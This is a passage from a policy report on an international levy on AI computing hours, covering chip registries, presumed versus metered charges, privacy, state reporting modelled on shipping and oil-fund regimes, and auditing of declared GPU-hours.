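The law would also have to define a group. Suppose the parent sells 70 per cent of subsidiary C to outside investors and keeps 30 per cent. If the law requires majority ownership, C and its 240,000 hours leave the group, and the group's levy falls to $2,400. If it requires only 25 per cent, C stays, but a company with four equal shareholders would belong to four groups, and the register would count its hours four times. The law should probably use majority ownership together with a test of who actually controls the company. It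 should also group companies that one person owns directly, without a parent company, because a founder could otherwise claim a separate allowance for each.

Alternatively, providers could charge 1 cent on every hour and let groups claim the allowance back. The group in the example would pay $9,800 with its rent and would have to list its subsidiaries to reclaim $5,000. It could still cheat by having each subsidiary claim separately, but this would require three false declarations, whereas under the first design it could avoid the levy by staying silent. Providers would not need to verify anyone for the levy, and only customers that wanted the allowance would have to identify themselves to the tax office.

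### What usage totals reveal

A register of GPU-hours by corporate group would contain information that companies guard closely. If a developer's use rose from 1 million hours one month to 20 million the next, anyone who saw the figures could guess that the developer had begun a large training run, perhaps months before it announced a model. A sudden fall might reveal a cancelled project. The largest cloud providers also develop AI, so they would want to know how much their competitors rent from other clouds.

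Companies might also fear that a government that can collect totals will later ask to see what the chips are doing. Lu examines how far the American constitution would allow this. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but in 1979 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect the numbers a person dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to apply the same reasoning to records of how much computing a customer bought and used.

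Customers have a stronger claim to privacy over the content of their work than over records such as hours of use, particularly if they have encrypted that content. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer "confidential computing", which hides data even from the provider while the chips process it. Lu argues that customers who take such steps can reasonably expect privacy. A law that forced providers to build a way around the encryption would probably also breach the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, because courts have treated some computer code as speech. A law that required providers to report facts they already hold, such as hours of use, would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

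A reporting duty can extend beyond totals. The 2024 draft, for example, called for providers to report models according to their capabilities, without indicating who would assess those capabilities or how. Lu notes that the draft covered only what providers already knew and did not require them to scan customers' work, but a later rule could require this. Lu's analysis also applies only to the United States, and an international levy would include countries with weaker protections.

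Supporters of a levy can reply that a tax office needs only billing totals. They are right about a flat levy, which would require even less information. A provider could report the total hours it rented to all its customers without naming any of them.

The reply is weaker once the levy has exemptions. To exempt a university, the tax office needs its name and proof of its status, but nothing about its research. A rate that depends on the customer's country also requires ownership records. An allowance for each corporate group requires names, owners and totals in one place, and that combination reveals the most about a company's plans. Refunds would limit this disclosure, because a developer that valued secrecy at more than $5,000 a month could pay the full levy and stay out of the register.

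Billing totals cannot show whether a use qualifies for an exemption. The American rule of November 2026 exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products, and a data centre that relies on this exemption needs some way to know what its customer runs. Suppose a levy exempted medical research, and the company on the imagined invoice saved $3,000 by attributing 300,000 of its 720,000 GPU-hours to drug discovery. If its data were encrypted, the provider could not check the claim, and the tax office could do so only by asking the company to open its code and data to an auditor.

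## Computing on owned hardware

Cloud computing generates invoices because one company rents chips to another. Owned hardware, meaning AI chips that their owner runs for its own use, generates none, so a levy based only on cloud invoices would miss it.

| Kind of site | Example | What somebody outside may have on record |
|---|---|---|
| A technology company's own data centres | Meta's | Chip deliveries, electricity |
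| A cluster built for one company | A drug company's supercomputer | Chip deliveries, electricity |
| Chips in a rented building | A bank's servers in a colocation centre | Chip deliveries, floor space, power |
| Government and military systems | A weapons laboratory's supercomputer | Often nothing public |

A site can move from owned to rented use. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for itself, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The administrators of a levy therefore have to classify each chip's hours as owned or rented use, since an owner may use a chip one month and rent it out the next.

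### How much would escape

Nobody publishes a register of who owns the world's AI chips. The best estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers them from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and companies' capital spending. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent and that of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing, so invoices would cover them well. Meta has no cloud division, so invoices would not cover its 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Nor would they cover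 the half of Google's AI computing that does not go to Google Cloud.

The table gives two estimates of how much computing power would escape the levy, in millions of H100 equivalents. The low estimate counts only chips owned by Google, Meta and xAI, and assumes that everyone else rents out every chip. The high estimate adds guessed shares of the other owners' chips (a fifth for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and half for Chinese companies and for all remaining owners).

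| Owner | Owned at end of 2025 | Own use, low | Own use, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 6.9 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Chinese companies | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everyone else | 4.2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 20.0 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

Between a quarter and a half of the world's AI computing power would probably escape the levy. At 1 cent per H100-equivalent hour, with every chip running all year, the lost revenue would be about $470 million to $820 million out of $1.75 billion.

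The true share could be even higher. Google Cloud's half includes the chips that run Google's Gemini models for business customers, who do not rent those chips by the hour. The estimates also leave out smuggled chips. The largest renters may become owners too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both want their own computing hardware, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026.

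It can also be unclear who counts as the owner here. Outside investors own part of some xAI data centres and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site, often through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose. The levy should fall on whoever operates the chips, because a levy on the legal owner could end up billing a shell company with no staff.

### The incentive to buy

Suppose two companies each use 1,000 chips for a whole year, or 8.76 million GPU-hours. One rents its chips at the hypothetical $2 an hour, for $17.52 million. The other owns its chips and has the same total costs, including the purchase price spread over several years. A levy on invoices applies only to the company that rents.

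| Levy per GPU-hour | Renter owes | Owner owes | Owner's advantage, as a share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $87,600 | $0 | 0.5% |
| 10 cents | $876,000 | $0 | 5% |
| 34 cents | $2.98 million | $0 | 17% |

Almost no one would build a data centre to avoid a levy of 1 cent, since it would save them only 0.5 per cent. But at 34 cents, the rate that would raise $3 billion from a million chips, many large users would at least work out the cost of buying their own hardware.

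But a company can become an owner without building anything. Its cloud provider could sell it the chips on credit, leave them in the same racks, and bill it for space, power and maintenance. The customer would pay about as much as before, but the invoice would no longer list GPU-hours. A customer with a million chips would avoid $87.6 million a year in levy even at the 1-cent rate.

### Treating own use as a sale

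An old solution to this problem in tax law is to treat a company as if it had sold the service to itself. The EU's law on value-added tax (VAT), *Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2006), allows member states to do this to prevent distortion of competition.

A bank, for instance, usually cannot reclaim all the VAT on what it buys, because much of its own business is exempt. If it pays an outside firm €100,000 for computing, at a VAT rate of 20 per cent, it may bear up to €20,000 of tax, but it bears none if its own staff do the work. The directive lets a country tax the in-house work as though the bank had bought it, but only where a buyer could not have deducted the whole tax. A levy on computing has no deduction for final users, so the same distortion would arise for all of them.

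European energy taxes work similarly. A company that generates electricity for its own use counts as a distributor and owes the tax, although countries may exempt small producers if they tax the fuel instead.

Because a levy on GPU-hours needs only a quantity, it avoids the disputes over invented prices that can arise with VAT on a self-supply. The owner of 1,000 chips would declare 8.76 million hours and pay the same $87,600 as the renter.

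Large owners could produce that declaration from their own logs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how AI companies could account for all their computing, to verify a slowdown in research that makes AI more capable. Each company would record every job in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type and the person responsible. It would then convert the different chips to a common unit and estimate its idle capacity. Once an outside auditor had checked the totals, the company would publish them, perhaps every two weeks.

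A levy could drop most of this scheme, including the hard part, which is deciding what each job was for, but it would still be vulnerable to cheating. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For an owner of a million chips, 6 per cent of the levy is $5.3 million. One of the tricks they worry about most is computing done outside the database. Checking the logged jobs, however carefully, would not reveal a hall of chips that the owner had never listed.

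### Senator Wyden's version

The American data-centre tax that Senator Wyden proposed on 6 August 2026 also has to deal with operators' use of their own data centres. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) describes it as a tax on data centres that mainly handle AI. The white paper defines data centres more broadly, as facilities that primarily contain equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. The tax base is the operator's gross receipts from its data centres in the United States, before deducting costs.

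Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff acknowledge that a company using its own data centre for its own AI service has no separate revenue to tax. Their remedy is the deemed minimum already described, calculated from the site's costs and a profit margin. It would also apply to a data centre that a very large company does not own but effectively controls through financing or guarantees.

The proposal therefore covers own use, but only by the largest operators. The suggested cut-off for operators is $25 billion of data-centre assets. At an assumed $50,000 per installed chip, a company could hold 400,000 chips, worth $20 billion, and stay below it. If the company used them all for its own work, it would have no receipts and so apparently no tax to pay. Under a levy of 1 cent per GPU-hour, it would owe $35 million a year. The white paper deliberately exempts only a smaller group, small corporate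 IT departments that serve a company's own workforce, provided the company does not sell AI or cloud services.

For all but the largest companies, the tax would also be reduced by the share of a data centre's assets that predate 2024. An operator with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 per cent less. There is little reason for an international levy to include this discount, because old chips that are still in use still supply computing power.

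The white paper does not propose taxing payments to data centres in other countries, but leaves the question for further consideration. It suggests weighing how far America's lead in data centres and other barriers would keep companies from moving abroad. For data centres in space, which Blue Origin and SpaceX have proposed to build, it would require American customers to withhold tax from their payments to any operator that claimed to be outside the United States. Withholding would not work for a company that runs its models on its own satellites, because there is no payment to withhold tax from.

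Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October. The package combines the excise tax on operators with the removal of several tax breaks for data centres, according to the Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

Another bill from August, by Representative Andrea Salinas, would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, Leddy reports. At the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, that is 2 cents per chip-hour. The charge doesn't depend on an invoice for computing, so it applies whether the chips are owned or rented. However, electricity use is an inaccurate measure of computing in other ways.

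### A registry from factory to scrapyard

A levy that counts chips needs a list of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, describes a registry that would give each advanced chip an identifier and track it from factory to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The paper rates the registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

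The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number, and the first buyer would confirm delivery. Every later sale would transfer the entry to the new owner. When a chip wore out, a licensed recycler would certify its destruction. An owner that started the year with 10,000 chips, bought 2,000, sold 500 and scrapped 300 should have 11,200 at the end. If an auditor found 11,000, the owner would go on paying for the missing 200 until it could show where they went.

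That last rule gives a seller a reason to report a sale, because the seller owes the levy until somebody else takes over the entry.

The list would have to start at the factory, because not all chips pass through an ordinary sale. Google designs its own TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates supply almost 4 million of the company's 5 million H100 equivalents. Few factories are involved, however. Fewer than two dozen made chips at the most advanced sizes in 2023, and high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, a figure that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier research.

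Smuggling is the most obvious way for chips to escape the levy. Epoch AI cites an estimate, which it warns is uncertain, that smugglers moved more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. The registry would show the last owner who reported honestly, and that owner would have to explain where the chips went.

Location checks could help. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network would show where a chip is but not how long it ran.

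### Presuming the hours

The simplest way to calculate hours of use from a register of chips is to presume the hours. If the law assumes that every registered chip works all year, a levy of 1 cent an hour comes to $87.60 per chip. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's accounts, 7 per cent of the computing is idle because of spare machines, breakdowns and racks not yet in use. Allowing for that would reduce the charge to $81.47.

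The date the presumption starts matters more than the allowance. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take time to reach a data centre and be installed. If the presumption began when chips left the factory, owners would pay at a rate of $350 million to $700 million a year for 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents that could not yet compute anything. Charging from the day a chip is first switched on would be fairer, but owners could fake that date more easily. A fixed grace period is a reasonable compromise. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months after delivery to start earning money, and later that year it needed only weeks.

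Charging the levy on idle chips that a company owns is less unfair than it sounds, because a company that reserves cloud chips would also pay the levy on its idle hours. However, the renter can give up its chips in a month when it needs less computing, while the owner still has them.

### Counting inside the chip

On-chip metering would replace the presumption with a count that the chip's operator cannot easily alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs.

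The first design spreads the meter across the chip. Thousands of security blocks each hold a usage allowance, which runs down as the chip computes. To top it up, a block generates a random number and the authority returns a digitally signed licence, which the block checks against a key built into the silicon. The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is exposed on the chip's surface.

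This works like a prepaid electricity meter. When the allowance runs out, the blocks stop the chip from working. That seems drastic for a levy of 1 cent an hour, since a hospital that paid late could lose the use of the computer that reads its scans.

The second design puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. It monitors every instruction and every transfer of data in or out, and counts operations without counting any twice. If somebody breaks the seal, the processor can erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure. No one has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through the guarantee processor.

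The third uses counters that already exist. Nvidia's H100 can track its operations, memory accesses and power use. This is by far the cheapest option. It is also the weakest, because engineers built the counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware, its built-in software, can access them. The paper suggests using them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and sealed processors for international verification. That sounds right for safety rules, but under a levy even a cooperative taxpayer gains from a low reading, so the existing counters would need an independent check.

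O'Gara and colleagues class on-chip metering as "requires R&D", their category for plausible ideas with no working prototype. They cite an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. If work began now, that would be some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. They also list tampering, privacy, cost and the variety of chip designs as open problems. A levy on GPU-hours could use something simpler than a count of operations, such as a sealed clock that runs whenever the chip has power, but the clock would still have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time.

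### Four awkward cases

| Case | Registry | Presumed hours | On-chip meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Misses gaming cards | Overcharges part-time use | Accurate but costly |
| Self-hosted open models | Works | Works | Works |
| Chips already sold | Needs owners to come forward | Works once owners register | Mostly fails |
| Classified sites | Could list a total only | Reveals the number of chips | Would reveal activity |

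The registry would include small clusters of data-centre chips, but it would miss clusters of gaming cards unless it also covered millions of household computers. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and linked them together to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service. Requiring sellers to report bulk orders would help identify the larger clusters. The smaller ones are probably not worth pursuing, since the levy on ten cards running all year would be $876 even if each counted as a full chip.

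Self-hosted open models can escape a token tax because nobody sells the tokens. A charge on chips applies regardless of which model is running, so these models escape it only when they run on an unlisted chip, as a small model on a laptop does.

Chips already sold are harder to trace to their owners. Manufacturers have sales records, but Epoch AI points out that their immediate customer is often a company that assembles servers, so the records may name that company instead of the owner. A government could give owners a year to register, refuse them any deduction for unregistered equipment, and ask repair firms to check serial numbers.

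Chips built without meters cannot be fitted with them later, so their use could be measured only with the counters they already have. These chips would supply a shrinking share of the world's capacity as metered ones were added. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued and every new chip had a meter, the unmetered chips would supply 30 per cent of capacity after one year and 9 per cent after two. But developing the meters would take at least 18 months, and at the same rate the unmetered stock would grow about sixfold in that time.

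A meter is least plausible at classified sites. A defence ministry will not install a device that records when its computers are busy, still less one that depends on licences a foreign authority can withhold. It might agree to declare how many chips it has. The presumed charge on 10,000 chips is $876,000 a year, which the state could pay as a lump sum without disclosing what the chips do or where they are. Checking the declared number would be a matter for inspection between states.

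### A presumed charge or a metered one

A presumed charge needs a list of chips and one multiplication. A metered charge also needs new hardware, a way to read it, and someone to investigate when a meter breaks, but owners pay only for the hours their chips run.

The value of a meter to an owner depends on the levy rate. Suppose an owner's chips run 60 per cent of the time. At 1 cent an hour, the owner would pay $87.60 per chip each year under the presumption of constant use and $52.56 with a meter. The $35 saving is trivial compared with the cost of the chip and might not cover the cost of reading the meter. At 34 cents an hour, the difference is $1,191 per chip, and owners of lightly used clusters would have a real grievance.

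The presumption also changes owners' behaviour in marginal cases. It gives them a reason to rent out spare capacity, which is useful when chips are scarce. But it also penalises backup machines, and it might lead a university to scrap old chips that it switches on twice a year. Exempting chips that the owner has registered as out of service, and that an auditor can confirm are unplugged, would solve most of these problems.

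The presumption seems clearly better for a small levy. Large owners could choose to pay on logged hours instead if they accept an audit of their whole fleet, and a reliable on-chip meter could replace the logs if one is ever developed. A government with such a registry could charge for rented chips in the same way, by billing the operator $87.60 for each chip, which the operator could recover from its customers. The government would then need cloud invoices mainly to check an operator's claim that some of its chips were idle.

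## Reporting and audit between states

A company that declares its chips or computing hours to its own tax office gains from a low figure, while the government wants a true one. Under an international levy, the government also adds up these declarations and reports a national total to the international body, and it may then want a low figure too.

If three countries' data centres supply 5, 3 and 2 billion taxable GPU-hours a year, a levy of 1 cent an hour should bring the international body $100 million. Suppose the first country collects $50 million from its companies but declares only 4 billion hours. It then keeps $10 million that it owes the body. It gains less by under-declaring if the body sets a fixed budget of $100 million and charges each country a share in proportion to its declared hours. The first country then owes $44.4 million and keeps $5.6 million. The second owes $33.3 million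 instead of $30 million, and the third $22.2 million instead of $20 million, so both have a reason to check the first country's figures.

The body could also bill companies directly, as the oil pollution funds do. A government could then no longer keep the difference, but it might still understate the hours to lower its own companies' bills.

Countries may also have a motive to misreport their computing use to keep their capabilities secret. A country that truthfully declares 8.76 billion GPU-hours in a year must have at least a million chips, and monthly figures could show rivals when a large project had begun. An annual total published some months late reveals much less and is enough to calculate the levy.

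### Which country reports the hours

The company on the imagined invoice could be Brazilian and rent chips in Norway from a cloud provider headquartered in Ireland. All three countries would have some claim to the 720,000 GPU-hours.

| Rules in force | Norway reports | Ireland reports | Brazil reports | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway counts by data centre, Ireland by provider, Brazil by customer | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 | $21,600 |
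| Norway counts by customer, Ireland by data centre, Brazil by provider | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| All three count by data centre | 720,000 | 0 | 0 | $7,200 |

Any single rule for assigning chip-hours to a country would prevent double counting if every country applied it. The data centre's location is the best basis because a chip can be in only one place at a time and an inspector can visit it. A provider can move its headquarters on paper, and customers are hard to locate, as they are under Chicago's lease tax. If a job of 720,000 chip-hours ran partly in Norway and partly in Sweden, each country would report the hours on its own chips, and the total would still be 720,000.

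The oil pollution funds use a place rule of this kind, assigning oil to the country that receives it, and they publish the national totals. In IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026), India comes first with 246 million tonnes, or 17 per cent of the total. Singapore received 81 million tonnes, more than France or the United Kingdom, because it is a hub for refining and trade. A small country with many data centres would likewise report far more GPU-hours than its own people use. This does little harm, since operators can recover the levy from foreign customers.

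The place rule misses chips in countries that have not joined. A fixed order of priority would catch most of them. The country of the data centre would report if it is a member. If it is not, the country of the provider's headquarters would report, or the customer's country if that one is not a member either. If Norway stayed out, Ireland would report all 720,000 hours and Brazil none. Ireland would have to rely on the provider's records, because its inspectors could not visit the site. For a data centre in orbit, the country that registers the satellite could report, as happens with ships.

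### Fuel reports from ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, already collects measurements of a physical quantity, fuel use, from private operators through governments. Since 2019, ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, have had to record how much of each fuel they burn. These ships produce about 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to the IMO.

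The operator does the measuring. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS, 2026) examined 212 submissions and found that 56 per cent relied on fuel delivery notes, about 22 per cent on tank monitoring and 21 per cent on flow meters. Fuel delivery notes are commercial documents, much like the invoices that a levy on GPU-hours would use.

After the year ends, the operator reports the ship's total to the flag state, the country that registers the ship. The flag state has until 31 May to check the report and issue a declaration of compliance, and until 30 June to send the data to IMO. Flag states compete for ships, as governments compete for data centres, so they have some reason to be lenient.

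IMO received 2024 data from 29,690 ships, 82.1 per cent of its target, according to the Nautical Institute's *Marine Environment and Net Zero at the IMO*. Those ships burned 223 million tonnes of fuel. A tax that billed only them would have missed nearly a fifth of the ships it was meant to cover, but the share of fuel missed could have been different.

Even careful records of the same thing can disagree. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) summarises a cruise industry study that fitted two ships with equipment to measure carbon dioxide directly. The readings were 2.40 and 4.06 per cent lower than the figures calculated from fuel use. An auditor who treated any gap of 3 per cent or more as fraud would have accused one of these ships.

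IMO publishes an annual summary that does not identify any ship. At its meeting in spring 2026, the committee agreed to give governments access to data that identify individual ships. Russia wanted access to require the flag state's consent. Under the compromise, a government can require its express approval before its ships' data enter the database that names them. Cyprus and Germany argued that a government that withholds its data should not see anyone else's. The United States reserved its position, partly because the new text had come late. The change takes effect in September 2027 unless enough parties to the treaty object.

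A levy could not let governments withhold the totals that determine their bills. It might let them withhold details of individual data centres, if the international body's own inspectors could still see those details.

### When a government does not report its oil

Members of the 1992 Fund, the main oil pollution fund, must tell it each year which companies owe contributions and how much oil each received. The reports for 2024 were due by 30 April 2025. By 1 October, 95 of the 124 reporting entities (121 states and three autonomous Caribbean territories) had submitted reports, according to IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025). Those reports covered an estimated 97 per cent of the oil, and the fund expected 17 of the missing ones to be "nil" reports.

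Some governments have gone much longer without reporting. IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026) lists 30 states with reports outstanding at the end of 2025. The Dominican Republic had never sent a report in 26 years of membership, nor had Syria in 16.

The 1992 Fund postpones paying compensation to a government and its public authorities if the government has two or more reports outstanding, or if companies in the country have owed contributions for two years. It still assesses their claims. By the end of February 2026 this applied to 15 states, according to IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026). Another sanction barred 36 states from the fund's executive committee and from nominating members of its audit body.

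The members extended these sanctions in November 2025 to cover the fund's financial losses from non-reporting. One delegation objected that the treaties do not allow the fund to postpone valid claims (IOPC Funds, 2025). An AI oversight body would have less to withhold, because it would pay no compensation. It could suspend a government's vote or refuse it technical help, but neither would matter much to a government that never wanted oversight.

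The fund can also estimate the missing quantities and bill companies for them, including for past years. IOPC Funds' *Mesures visant à encourager la soumission des rapports sur les hydrocarbures* (2025) describes the first attempt. In October 2024 the fund sent six governments its estimates, and in March 2025 it issued invoices. Panama responded by filing every missing report. For 2016 to 2022, it declared on average 50 per cent less oil than the fund had estimated. Panama and the fund's staff thought that transfers between ships, coastal traffic and oil received by small companies might explain the difference. The fund accepted Panama's figures and based its bills on them. The other five governments sent nothing, so the estimated invoices for companies in those states became final.

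Panama's case suggests that an estimate can get a government to report, but that estimates from outside data can be wrong by a factor of two. If the fund had estimated half the true quantity instead of double, Panama would have been better off not reporting. A levy on computing should therefore deliberately estimate high and correct the figure once a government supplies evidence.

A minimum charge reduces the incentive to under-report. The Supplementary Fund, which offers extra compensation, treats every member as having received at least one million tonnes of oil. Ten states fell below that in 2024 and would have had to pay for the shortfall, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received 2024* (2026), but the fund needed no money that year. A compute levy could treat each member as having at least 1,000 chips in use all year, so every member would pay at least $87,600 and would save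 nothing by hiding its first 1,000 chips.

By November 2025, companies had paid 99.58 per cent of all contributions the 1992 Fund had levied. That figure does not include contributions the fund never billed because nobody reported the oil.

A levy on computing would also depend on fewer governments. The largest receiver of oil accounts for 17 per cent of the total, whereas five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of their chips are abroad, but without the United States the levy would surely lose far more revenue than the oil fund loses through all its late reporters.

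### Comparing four records

The 1992 Fund's staff have systematically compared oil reports with commercial trade data since 2025. Computing offers more records to compare, such as those for a data centre with 20,000 registered chips over a 30-day month.

| Record | Reading | GPU-hours it implies | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | 20,000 chips | At most 14.4 million | ± 0.15 million |
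| Operator's declaration | 8 million rented, 2 million own use | 10 million | ± 0.1 million |
| Electricity meter | 26.84 million kilowatt-hours | 13 million | ± 1.3 million |
| Invoices | $16 million at about $2 an hour | 8 million rented | ± 0.4 million |

The error ranges are invented, and each is meant to contain 95 of every 100 honest readings. Real ranges would have to come from tests. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest AI training, which suggests that little testing has been done.

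The electricity reading must be converted to GPU-hours. This example assumes that an unallocated chip accounts for 0.6 kilowatts of the building's power, including its server and cooling, and that an allocated chip accounts for 2 kilowatts on average. With no customers, the building would use 8.64 million kilowatt-hours in the month. Each allocated GPU-hour adds 1.4 kilowatt-hours, so the remaining 18.2 million kilowatt-hours on the meter correspond to 13 million GPU-hours.

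The invoices match the 8 million rented hours in the declaration, but the electricity use suggests 3 million more hours in total than the operator declared, worth $30,000 in levy. The missing hours are more likely to be the operator's own use than rentals, since own use produces no invoice.

An auditor needs a threshold for opening an inquiry. If two records have independent errors, the margin on the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the declaration and the electricity record, that is the square root of 0.1² + 1.3², or about 1.3 million hours. If the errors follow a bell curve and the auditor investigates every excess above 1.3 million hours, about 25 of every 1,000 honest data centres would face an inquiry each month. A cut-off of 2 million hours, a fifth of what this operator declared, would reduce that to one or two. The operator's gap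 of 3 million hours is well above both cut-offs.

Electricity use higher than the reported computing would explain is only a reason for the auditor to ask questions. The month may have been hot, the building may contain unreported storage servers, or customers may have run their chips unusually hard. The auditor can check the operator's explanation against weather records, an equipment list or the allocation logs.

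An operator that hid 1 million hours every month would stay below the monthly cut-off. Over a year it would hide 12 million, which exceeds the equivalent annual cut-off of about 7 million because random errors partly cancel over time. An error that is the same every month does not cancel. If 2 kilowatts is the wrong figure for this building, correcting it requires measuring the power that a sample of racks draws.

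Auditors can also use the registry to detect undeclared chips. If 20,000 chips were registered but the electricity used in a month implied 17 million GPU-hours, more than those chips could supply, the auditor would look for chips that were not on the list.

One government may control several of the records an international body would use to audit it. Its tax office receives the declarations, and it may own the electricity company. The body should therefore give most weight to records held in other countries. Foreign customers keep copies of their invoices, and chip makers know roughly how many chips they have shipped to each country.

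Suppose manufacturers have shipped 500,000 chips to a country that declares 2 billion GPU-hours a year. Running all year, those chips could supply 4.38 billion, so the declaration covers 46 per cent. Some may not be running yet, but even if only 60 per cent are, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, the government would have to account for about 630 million hours. It might have a good explanation, such as a trader having sent chips on to another country, a problem much like the one with Panama's oil.

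### What inspectors could check now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. It concludes that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, provided governments let inspectors in.

| Check | Readiness in their review | Does a flat levy need it? |
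|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under a year | Yes |
| Inspectors count a random sample of chips | Possible now, with access | Yes |
| Cameras that watch for chips leaving | Possible now, with access | Rarely |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Strong precedent | Useful |
| Chips that prove their own location | At least two years | Useful, not essential |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | One to two years, plus a year to produce and fit | No |
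| Classifying jobs when a state is trying to hide them | Difficult | No |
| Re-running declared jobs at a site both sides trust | Needs development | No |

Inspectors can detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. If a government has secretly moved 1,000 of the 20,000 registered chips elsewhere, each randomly chosen serial number has a 5 per cent chance of belonging to a missing chip. An inspector who looks for 100 randomly chosen chips has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 200 chips have been moved, the chance falls to 63 per cent, and the inspector would need to look for about 300 to raise it to 95 per cent.

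This test finds chips that are on the list but not in the building. To find chips that are in the building but not on the list, the inspector has to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry. Neither test finds a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart think one would be too easy to hide, so they would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings.

A few of the checks in the table would cost too much relative to the revenue from the levy. A year's levy on the whole data centre, with every chip in use, is $1.75 million. A visit every year or two seems proportionate, but permanent cameras and a guarded perimeter do not.

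### Late payments and missed training runs

A levy can tolerate errors because countries can correct their payments later. If an auditor discovers in 2030 that a country failed to report 100 million GPU-hours for 2028, the country can pay the missing $1 million with interest. The body collecting the levy loses little by using an estimate in the meantime.

Back-payment can correct an underpaid levy, but it would not remedy a breach of a treaty that limited the size of training runs. The developer would already have the forbidden model and could copy it in hours.

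A gap in the records that barely affects levy revenue can be large enough to hide a major run. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million GPU-hours and would incur a levy of only $70,000. A country with a million H100s that understated its hours by 1 per cent would underpay by $876,000, which its neighbours could tolerate. But the missing 87.6 million hours would be enough for a run of 1.24 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold in California's law.

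Exemptions have a similar effect. Exempting a fleet of 1,000 chips from a levy would lose little revenue, but 1,000 H100s running continuously could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under ten months. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could also train one large model together, so an agreement may have to monitor quite small data centres.

The two systems would also face different opponents. A company that evades a levy of 1 cent an hour saves 0.5 per cent of its computing costs. Scher and Thiergart plan for a state that has physical access to the chips, puts its best engineers to work on them and is willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They want verification to make a violation vastly harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures may still be useful in combination.

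Under one approach to enforcing a limit, a data centre would account for enough of its chip-hours to show that too few remained for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the declared hours were used for, which a flat levy does not require. The best tools for this, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are still undeveloped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that they need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

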